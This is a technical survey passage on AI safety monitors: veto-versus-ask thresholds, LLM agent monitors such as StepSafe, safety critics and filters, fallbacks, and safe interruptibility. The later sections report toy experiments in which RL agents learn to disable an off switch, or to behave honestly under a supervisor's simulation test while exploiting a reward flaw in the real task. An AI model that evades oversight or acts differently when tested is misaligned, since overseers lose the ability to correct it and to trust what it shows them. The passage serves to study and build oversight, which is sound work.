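The right decision threshold for a monitor depends on how much loss its errors cause. Let p be the probability that the proposed action leads to catastrophe, L the loss from that catastrophe, and c the loss from blocking an action that would have been safe. Assume that the fallback action is harmless and that blocking a dangerous action causes no loss.

Letting the action go ahead has an expected cost of pL. A veto has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because it does harm only if the action was safe. The veto is better when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

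p > c/(c + L).

If the penalty is 100 for a catastrophe and 10 for a needless block, the monitor should block any action whose probability of catastrophe exceeds 10/110, or about 0.09. It should therefore block some actions that are probably safe.

Suppose the monitor can also ask a person, at a cost of k, and the answer is always right. The person allows safe actions and blocks dangerous ones, so the total cost is k for any p. Asking is best when k is below both pL and (1 − p)c, which means p lies between k/L and 1 − k/c. With k = 1, this range runs from 0.01 to 0.9. At p = 0.5, going ahead has an expected cost of 50, a veto 5 and a question 1. The monitor should allow actions with p below this range without comment and veto those with p above it.

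Most of this range lies above the old veto threshold of 0.09, so the main use of questions here is to let through safe actions that the monitor would otherwise block. If k exceeds cL/(c + L), about 9.1 in this example, asking is never the best choice. For a fast-moving car, waiting for an answer may cause an accident, so k is very large and the monitor has to choose between allowing and blocking.

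The weakest assumption is that the answer is always right. Suppose instead that the person approves a dangerous action with probability m and refuses a safe one with probability f. The expected cost of asking becomes

k + pmL + (1 − p)fc.

If the person wrongly approves one in ten dangerous actions and wrongly rejects one in ten safe ones, asking is best only for p between about 0.02 and 0.42. At p = 0.5, asking now has an expected loss of 6.5, compared with 5 for an outright veto, so the veto is better. The upper limit falls so far because mistakenly approving a dangerous action causes the largest loss. If the person is wrong more than about 44 per cent of the time, asking is never worthwhile with these losses.

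All these thresholds are also valid only if p is a true probability, and a monitor's score often isn't. Half of the fear model's training examples are dangerous states. If only 1 per cent of the states the agent meets are dangerous, a perfectly trained fear model gives a score of 0.5 to a state whose true probability of being dangerous is 0.01. The veto threshold of 0.09 then corresponds to a score of about 0.91. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 per cent for their alarm and found that 50 per cent gave the best balance between early warnings and errors, though they advise designers to adjust it to the stakes. Even if the scores were true probabilities, a 50 per cent threshold would minimise total harm only if a false alarm were as harmful as a missed violation.

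### StepSafe: choosing the moment to intervene

The formulas treat each decision as the only chance to prevent the harm. In a longer task, a monitor can often let a doubtful step pass and decide later with more evidence, provided it does not wait too long. Gu and colleagues trained StepSafe, a monitor for language-model agents, to make this choice. Before each action, StepSafe reads the task, the access rules, the history and the proposed action. It then gives a short explanation and one of three verdicts: continue, ask or stop.

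To teach the monitor timing, the researchers mark three points in every unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. For example, an agent might plan to send customer records to an outsider (the first sign), copy them to a prohibited location (the violation), and then email them (the last chance to intervene). In many runs, two or all three points fall on the same step.

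StepSafe's reward during training depends on where a step falls among the landmarks:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step of a safe run, or before the first sign | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign until the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, if the harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
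| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Under this table, when the choice is between continuing and stopping, a false alarm and a miss at the last preventable step are equally bad, which implies a threshold of 0.5. But the training algorithm gives safe steps and steps that need intervention equal total weight, although about 85 per cent of the labelled steps are safe. Each step that needs intervention therefore counts between five and six times as much as a safe one, which lowers the implied threshold to roughly 0.15. Designers can also move the threshold by changing the rewards. When Gu and colleagues raised the reward for correctly continuing from 1 to 1.25, StepSafe flagged fewer safe runs and missed more unsafe ones.

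The treatment of questions is harder to justify. At the last preventable step, asking earns the same −1 as letting the harm happen, although a question pauses the task and a correct answer would prevent the harm. In the tests, though, a question at that step counts as a successful intervention if StepSafe rates the risk at 50 or more out of 100. The replay ends as soon as StepSafe asks a question, so no one answers it. The experiment therefore measures when StepSafe intervenes, but not whether asking works better than stopping.

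Training replayed each recorded run eight times and compared StepSafe's verdicts at each step across the replays, so a later mistake could not count against an earlier correct decision. Training also used StepSafe's false alarms. The model wrote rules explaining why a recurring false alarm was harmless, and the software kept only rules that did not also excuse a known violation.

Gu and colleagues tested the monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five collections. StepSafe comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters:

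| Monitor | Unsafe runs without timely intervention | Safe runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| SafePred | 36.1% | 65.2% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 75.8% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

StepSafe-4B beats StepGuard, SafePred and TS-Guard, the other monitors built to judge single steps, on both measures. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG miss far less, but they flag most safe runs. Gu and colleagues class both monitors as judges of whole runs, which may explain why both do badly on runs still in progress. The two general-purpose commercial models at the bottom of the table beat StepSafe-4B on both measures.

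Which monitor is preferable depends on the size of the losses and on how common unsafe runs are. If the losses given earlier apply per run and 10 runs in 1,000 are unsafe, the expected loss without a monitor is 1,000. If StepSafe-4B vetoes every run it flags, the loss rises to about 2,260, because it blocks 198 safe runs. With ShieldAgent, the loss is about 6,510. Vetoing with ShieldAgent gives a lower loss than vetoing with StepSafe-4B only if more than about one run in six is unsafe.

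Both monitors become better than no monitor if each flagged run leads to one question, which adds 1 to the loss and receives a correct answer. The loss is then about 480 with StepSafe-4B and 700 with ShieldAgent. A monitor that is too inaccurate to have a veto can still be useful for deciding when to ask a question, if the answers are good.

The timeliness figures depend on landmarks that a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, placed after reading each complete run. A second model then checked them using only what was visible at each step. The safe or unsafe verdicts came from the original collections. Gu and colleagues show that the monitors rank almost identically whether or not they must intervene in time. This is some reassurance against gross errors in the landmarks, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because the runs are short and leave little room for an intervention to come too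 late. StepSafe-8B also performs almost exactly as well as GPT-5.6 Luna does as a monitor, with 21.0 per cent of unsafe runs missed and 74.9 per cent of safe runs unflagged.

### The Oversight Game: an agent that learns when to ask

StepSafe decides from outside whether the agent should stop for a question, whereas *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves that decision to the agent. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. A learning layer around the policy chooses whether to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask", and at the same time the overseer chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The overseer can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

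The overseer therefore has no veto over an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to defer when nobody can force it to. Their model concerns cooperative agents and overstretched overseers, and doesn't protect against an agent that wants to avoid scrutiny.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human does not lose. It rests on two assumptions. First, the interaction must be a potential game, meaning that when either player alone changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as a shared function does. Second, the rest of the human's value, after subtracting the shared function, must not rise when the agent asks more often. If the agent gains by the switch, the shared function rises by the same amount and the rest of the human's value does not fall, so the human does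 not lose.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, as in the experiments. The guarantee is then true by definition, since whatever benefits the agent benefits the human equally. The hard part is then writing a reward that expresses the human's interests. Overman and Bayati use a penalty for each unsafe action, plus small penalties for asking and overseeing. If some joint policy is perfectly safe, one of the safe policies needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight further without risking an unsafe action.

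They also calculate how large the penalty must be for the best policy overall to be safe. The proof has a gap, because it counts every violation at the full penalty, but the discounted return multiplies the penalty for a violation t steps ahead by γᵗ. Deterring a violation far in the future would need a larger penalty than the formula gives.

In the first experiment, the researchers placed lava in the path of a fixed policy that had already learned to cross a grid. The overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with random safe moves. Violations stopped after about 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the agent asked at about 28 per cent of steps. The agent and overseer learned this from violations during training, so the method would need a simulator or some other protection where violations could cause real harm.

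The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant with access to email, payments or other tools receives an incomplete instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small decision problem with probabilities and penalties. Language models played both the agent and the overseer, so no humans took part. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer checked 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. Both rates had started at around 85 per cent for risky steps and 40 to 50 per cent for safe ones, so the larger change was at safe steps.

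One scenario shows how the penalties produce this behaviour. A user asks the assistant to unlock the door for everyone invited to a party, without saying which email contains the guest list. Guessing has an 80 per cent chance of letting in the wrong people, at a penalty of 40, so the expected loss is 32. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3. A second risky step follows, because the user has not said when access should end. Overman and Bayati put the value of asking only at these two steps at about +21, but they subtract the penalty for one consultation instead of two. The corrected figure is between 10 and 13, still far better than −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking.

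In these scenarios, consulting the overseer always prevents the violation, so the experiment, like the simple formula, assumes perfect answers. This assumption hardly affects the decision to ask about the guest list. If the overseer approved a wrong list with probability m, the expected loss from asking would be 6 + 32m, ignoring tasks that the overseer halts. Asking would still be better than guessing unless m exceeded about 0.8. But an overseer who approved only one wrong list in ten would still let the wrong people in 8 per cent of the time, which would break the promise of zero violations.

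## How far ahead a monitor must look and what replaces a vetoed action

A catastrophe is locally avoidable if an overseer can prevent it by changing the agent's next action, and non-local if earlier actions have already made it unavoidable, as with most lost points in Pong. Driving involves both kinds. All the violations in the Oversight Game's lava grid were locally avoidable, as were all the catastrophes on which Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL.

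A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If developers train a classifier on the last action before each collision, it learns to flag cars that are a metre or two from an obstacle, which is too late for a veto to prevent the collision. If they ask a person to label earlier actions, the person has to judge from a picture whether the obstacle is 39 or 41 metres away and how good the brakes are.

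A monitor that scores one action at a time can still prevent non-local catastrophes if its training labels reflect what can follow each action. The fear radius is a crude way to produce such labels, because the designer has to guess how many steps ahead the warning should come.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the chance of a future violation, discounted so that later violations count for less. It resembles an ordinary value estimate but predicts violations instead of rewards. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it by the recursion

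Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ is separate from the one for rewards. A violation scores 1, and any other state-action pair scores γ times the average score one step later. Training spreads high scores backwards from each violation to the states and actions that lead to it, much as the reward for the exit spread along Murphy's corridor.

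Suppose γ is 0.9 and the monitor vetoes every action that scores above 0.5. An action that makes a violation certain at the next step scores 0.9. If the certain violation is six steps away, the action scores 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and at seven steps it scores about 0.48. The monitor therefore vetoes an action that leads to a certain violation only if the violation is at most six steps away.

If the car's controller makes ten decisions a second, six steps cover only 12 metres, so the veto comes much too late. Raising γ to 0.97 extends the range to 22 steps, or 44 metres, which leaves just enough room to brake.

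The score mixes probability with delay. A 59 per cent chance of a violation at the next step scores 0.53, the same as a certain violation six steps away, so the score can't serve directly as the probability p in the earlier formulas for when to veto. A discount factor γ close to 1 brings the score closer to a true probability. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ was too high, the estimated risk spread so widely that the critic could hardly tell safe states from unsafe ones.

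### Where the violation labels come from

The critic needs to know which states are violations, but nobody has to work out which earlier action caused them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples before the agent began its task. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent in different places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm pulls one block out from among others, they added random noise to its movements near the block so that it often knocked something over. These violations are real, but people can supervise them and choose settings where they do no harm.

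When no sensor or formula can supply the labels, a person could mark the moments in a recording when something has gone wrong. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures that are hard to define, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. It then looks ahead using a world model, a learned simulator of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. People can easily recognise a spill, and the critic learns which movements lead to one. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user can specify a new kind of failure with an image while the system is in use.

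Developers could reuse HIRL's labels in the same way by counting each human block as a violation. The critic would then predict the probability that a person will have to step in, but it would learn nothing about dangers the person overlooked.

A world model still needs examples of failure in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed the robot entering a forbidden region. When the model simulated an entry, the imagined robot jumped back to a safe place. A critic that learned from such predictions would treat the region as harmless.

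### Recovery RL

Recovery RL is an early system of this kind, and its tasks are modest compared with those of the humanoid robots of 2026, but later work still uses its split between a task policy and a recovery policy. The task policy is trained only to earn reward. Its proposed action goes ahead if the safety critic's score for that action is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the recovery policy, which is trained to lower the critic's score, chooses the action. The critic and the recovery policy learn first from the recorded violations, then keep learning alongside the agent.

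Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, four involving navigation and two involving pulling out blocks, and on a surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. They compared it with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. In simulation, Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On the real robot, it achieved 3 times as many, though each method had only three runs. These ratios combine success with safety, so they don't mean that violations fell by the same factors.

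Skipping the advance learning from violations reduced performance sharply, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy during the task did much less damage. In one of the block tasks, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but that policy could not prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a person instead, which would help only if the warning came early enough for the person to prevent the violation.

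### Overestimating risk on purpose

A safety critic's most dangerous error is to underestimate a risk. A search for safe actions tends to find these errors, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is often one whose risk the critic has underestimated. (The same selection effect makes an agent's value estimates too high.)

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore biases the critic towards caution. Besides fitting the recursion, training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions in the recorded data. These two adjustments cancel out where the policy's actions match the recorded ones, so the estimated risk rises mainly for actions the agent has rarely tried. Before each step, the software samples up to 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated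 risk, even if all of them exceed the threshold.

They prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

The designer chooses χ, the acceptable chance of failure, and δ, which limits how much the policy may change in one update. ζ is the sampling error from estimating the old policy's failure rate over a limited number of episodes. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much an action adds to the risk, and ε is the largest change in true risk that the new policy's next action causes in any state. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, which is the formal reason for making the critic cautious.

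The guarantee assumes that each update satisfies its constraints and that the critic overestimates risk on average in the states the agent visits. The bound can also be very loose. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. The bound then exceeds 1, and so doesn't limit the chance of failure, unless ε is below about 0.0007 or the overestimate cancels this term.

In simulated robot tasks, the method cut failure rates during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with the limit χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early on, because the critic was still inaccurate and the agent could learn what counted as a failure only by failing. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

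### Whose future the critic should predict

The recursion does not specify which policy chooses the next action, a′. Suppose the car is 60 metres from an obstacle and the agent has not yet learned to brake. The critic's risk estimate is high if the agent chooses all future actions, so the monitor intervenes at once, but low if the recovery policy chooses them, because the car needs only 40 metres to stop.

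*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction precise by defining a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome follows whatever the agent does, perhaps many steps later. A car travelling at full speed 30 metres from the obstacle is in a dead end, although it has not yet hit anything.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea to hospital records of patients with sepsis. Their critic's score is the minimum probability of a bad outcome, given the best possible later treatment. If a treatment has at least an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, their rule allows a policy to choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. They estimate that 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died reduced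 the chance of survival, and that the critic detected serious decline 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. Because the data are records of past treatment, nobody could test whether other treatments would have saved the patients.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that a monitor with a veto should predict what will happen under the recovery policy. In Recovery RL's equations, the critic predicts outcomes under the task and recovery policies combined. Zhang and colleagues object that it in effect predicts outcomes under the task policy, which is untrained when the critic starts learning, so many safe states look dangerous. They compare the agent to a learner driver who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that they are too dangerous to practise on. With an expert ready to take over, the learner can keep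 practising there.

They also show how to choose the threshold. Suppose the environment has no randomness, every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, and the critic correctly predicts violations under a perfect recovery policy. An action that leads to a safe state then scores 0, and one that leads to a dead end scores at least γᴴ, so a threshold of γᴴ separates them. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the threshold is about 0.12.

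In a navigation task with several hazards, the new method earned an average reward of 14.1 and had 236 violations during training, while Recovery RL earned 1.2 and had 408. The result was less clear for a four-legged robot. Both methods earned about 7.0, and the new one had more violations during training (706 against 546) but fewer in the final test.

Which future the critic should predict depends on what the supervisor can do next. If the supervisor can also veto the following action, recovery can begin then, so the critic should predict the recovery policy's future. If it can only sound an alarm that may go unanswered, the critic should predict the agent's own future. Predicting the recovery policy's future gives the agent more freedom but leaves less room for error, because the agent may go right up to the last point from which recovery is possible. If the recovery policy is less skilful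 than the critic predicts, the veto comes too late.

### Learned safety filters since 2025

Engineers call a monitor combined with a fallback a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower long-run reward below that of the best policy that is always safe. Like Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, a perfect filter blocks only actions after which the agent might be unable to stay safe. The proof also assumes that training starts in states from which the agent can stay safe and that the environment's rules don't change.

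Their experiments with a simulated car show how much harder it is to build such a filter. One version relied on a learned safety critic and reduced violations but did not eliminate them, because the critic made errors. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car would reach a known safe state within a fixed time. This version had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its agents earned at least as much reward as those without a filter. It succeeded because this car is always safe once it has stopped and because the filter could test each action in a simulator, two advantages that many agents lack.

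Designers can limit the share of dangerous actions that a filter accepts even without a known safe state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) label an action dangerous if the fallback policy fails to recover after it. They set the filter's threshold using dangerous examples that it did not see in training. To accept at most 5 per cent of dangerous actions, they need at least 19 such examples. With exactly 19, the filter must refuse every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring example.

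This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which refuses more safe actions. If a filter can't distinguish one dangerous situation from nine safe ones, it has to refuse all ten to block the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels in a navigation task. The filter refused the fewest safe actions when it had its own image-processing network, trained only on those labels, instead of sharing the planner's.

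The 5 per cent limit applies to each dangerous proposal, so an agent that makes 100 of them may get about five past the filter. The guarantee also requires new dangerous actions to resemble the examples used to set the threshold. This condition fails if the agent learns to exploit the filter's gaps, as the Road Runner agent did with HIRL's blocker.

*ProbGuard* (2025) applies the same forward-looking approach to language-model agents. It estimates the probability that a run will remain safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold the user sets.

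### What replaces a vetoed action

A filter is only as good as its fallback. The main options suit different situations:

| Fallback | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The system is safe at rest | Inaction can cause the accident |
| Take a fixed action | One action averts every catastrophe, as in HIRL's Pong | Few tasks are this simple |
| Choose again | The agent's policy sometimes proposes a safe action | Every new proposal may be dangerous |
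| Use a recovery policy | The policy has learned from enough dangerous situations | It may be too weak, or may obstruct the task |
| Hand over to a person | There is time for the person to understand and act | Delay, and the cost of human attention |

Language-model agents usually fall back on refusal, which can be dangerous. In an example from *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, and refusing to steer causes a crash.

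Pandya and colleagues train the monitor together with a fallback policy that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. They use outcomes in the world for training, such as a collision or a bank balance that falls below the user's living costs, instead of labels on the agent's text. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, their monitors were more accurate than existing text-based monitors, with no loss of task performance.

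A filter can also correct an action instead of replacing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) makes the smallest change to the proposed action that its safety critic accepts. This suits a steering angle, which the filter can adjust by a few degrees, but not an all-or-nothing action such as sending an email.

Even a capable recovery policy can stop an agent from reaching its goal. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose goal lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot towards the obstacle and the recovery policy drives it back, so it moves back and forth without reaching the goal. This sometimes continued after training had finished. To address this, they give the task policy extra reward for choosing actions close to the recovery policy's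 when the risk is high.

Sometimes no safe action remains, and the fallback has to limit the harm. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to change the agent's action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below a limit. The penalty for exceeding the limit is large, so if every action would exceed the limit, the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm.

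The filter was tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep out of areas that represented people. In ordinary walking, 99.95 per cent of runs were safe with the filter, compared with 80.37 per cent without one, and the robot kept 97 per cent of its reward. With a filter based on a simple hand-written model of its movement, the robot was equally safe but kept at most 90 per cent of its reward.

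When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, 85.45 per cent of runs were safe with the filter, compared with 21.53 per cent without one and 84.52 per cent with the best hand-designed filter. If the push was too strong, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from the protected area. In runs where every method failed, the robot with the filter went 40 per cent less deep into the area on average than the robot without one. The filter has no formal guarantee, and its measure of harm counts only how far the robot enters the area, not how hard it would hit a person.

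## How a learning agent responds to being overruled

A fallback action can prevent the immediate harm, but if the agent is still learning, the override also affects its training, because the environment responds to the fallback action instead of the one the agent chose. Depending on the training algorithm and what the software records, the agent may keep learning as if nobody had intervened, or it may learn to avoid the supervisor.

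An agent can learn something lasting from a veto only while its training continues. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before a policy is selected, to which the policy can adapt, from those made afterwards, to which it can't. A language-model agent with frozen parameters can still react to a veto within a session, because the refusal appears in the text it reads.

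### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes then yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to neglect the more important job.

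Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so they want interruptions to have no lasting effect on what the agent learns. They call an agent safely interruptible if its policy, despite interruptions during training, approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their model, an interrupted agent follows a substitute policy π_INT instead of its own policy π. The probability of executing action a in state s is

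θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s),

where I(s) is how likely the supervisor's rule is to call for an interruption in that state, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. During training, θ rises towards 1.

Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. It updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does there. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so if an interruption forces a poor action, that action's low value also lowers the estimates for the choices that led to it.

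In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in one state, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also earn 1 at every step by taking a route through a second state, for a total of 2, but an interruption in the second state forces an action that earns nothing. If interruptions there take effect at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe-Sarsa, a variant whose update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption made the agent do something else. They warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the data is likely to introduce another bias.

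"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The paper presents this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. Since no computer could run this agent, the proof shows only that high capability and safe interruptibility are compatible in principle.

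### Which overrides each algorithm takes into account

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other kinds of override and other algorithms. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard model. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a supervisor, that probability is π(a|s). A simple veto sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest.

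The function can depend on the whole policy, not just on what the agent proposes in the current state, so it also covers a supervisor who examines the agent's neural network or tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act.

In an ordinary environment, the standard objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they lead to different ones. Q-learning looks for estimates that satisfy

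Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without a supervisor.

For Sarsa, the result depends on which next action the update uses. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe-Sarsa, draws this action from the agent's policy and reaches the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed, so its estimates include the effects of later overrides. But it chooses the action with the highest estimate without accounting for the chance that this action will be overridden. In some environments, Empirical Sarsa has no stable policy to settle on.

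Algorithms that maximise reward directly take every override into account. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most total reward, without assuming anything about how that reward came about.

Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that can result from overruling an agent. An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by steering towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by hiding or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by shaping its policy to suit the supervisor, for instance by making its network look harmless on inspection. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither incentive, empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and direct reward maximisation creates both.

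### Three toy environments

The researchers tested four algorithms in small environments. In the first, the agent crosses a grid and may be stopped on the way unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the second, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions are then random and it struggles to reach its goal.

The third environment has a real task and a simulated copy, and the agent chooses which to enter. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In the real task, the agent earns a reward of 2 for doing the work as intended and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3.

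| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the simulation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Enters the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and is stopped |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Enters the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task |

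About 10 per cent of the time, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose. The final policies therefore earn an average of −2.6 with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, 0.6 with empirical Sarsa and 2.7 with the evolution strategy, compared with 1.8 for an honest agent. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may still be preferable, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor, while the evolution strategy conceals it.

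An agent that ignores overrides when it learns won't learn to avoid its supervisor, but it also won't learn to avoid damage to its own ability to act, such as the damage the whisky causes in one of the two grid environments. None of the four algorithms behaved well in both environments.

In the simulation test, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The off-switch results were less stable, and individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies during training. The evolution strategy also needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others to find its deceptive policy. An incentive to deceive a supervisor may therefore take a long time to affect behaviour.

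### What the software records

Q-learning ignores overrides only if the software credits the outcome to the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the override becomes part of the environment's response to that proposal, and Q-learning takes it into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer could use this difference to make the agent avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. The method works only for overrides that depend on the current state and the agent's choice there, so it would not cover the simulation test.

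A penalty for blocked actions has a similar effect. In Abel and colleagues' lava grid, the agent learns that its proposed step left it in place and lost it 200 points. The veto becomes part of the environment the agent learns about, which is useful if the designer wants it to stop proposing the step. But the agent can also avoid the penalty by finding dangerous actions that the monitor misses, as the Road Runner agent did. False alarms bring penalties too, so the agent may learn to avoid safe situations that the monitor wrongly flags, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors.

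### Actions the agent never gets to try

The proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent veto makes this impossible. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1 during training, so that the agent sometimes carries on after a person has pressed the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, also rules out interrupting them all the time.

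In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with its constants set to 1, an interruption fails with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and the agent explores at random with the same probability. If the state has four actions, the agent executes a given dangerous action at least 3.6 times on average in the first million visits. This may be acceptable if the action only gets a robot wet, but not if it causes a collision with a pedestrian.

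If a supervisor blocks an action every time, the agent may never correct its estimate of that action's value. In Murphy's corridor, suppose the supervisor always blocks the move up from the top square, and the agent's estimate for this move starts at 1.5 instead of 0. The agent never makes the move, so the estimate stays at 1.5. Q-learning then estimates the value of moving up from the middle square as 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, higher than its estimate for moving down towards the real reward. The agent therefore goes to the top square and keeps proposing the blocked move.

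A designer can prevent this by leaving forbidden actions out of the maximum in the update. But the estimates then reflect future vetoes, so the agent again has a reason to prefer states where the supervisor forbids fewer actions.

### Policy gradients and large models

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make actions that led to high returns more probable. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, in a single small experiment. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the override favoured whichever actions the policy made least probable. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the first action and received an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour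 the worst action, so that the override would often produce the best one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost equally between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignored the override. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation of its behaviour to future work.

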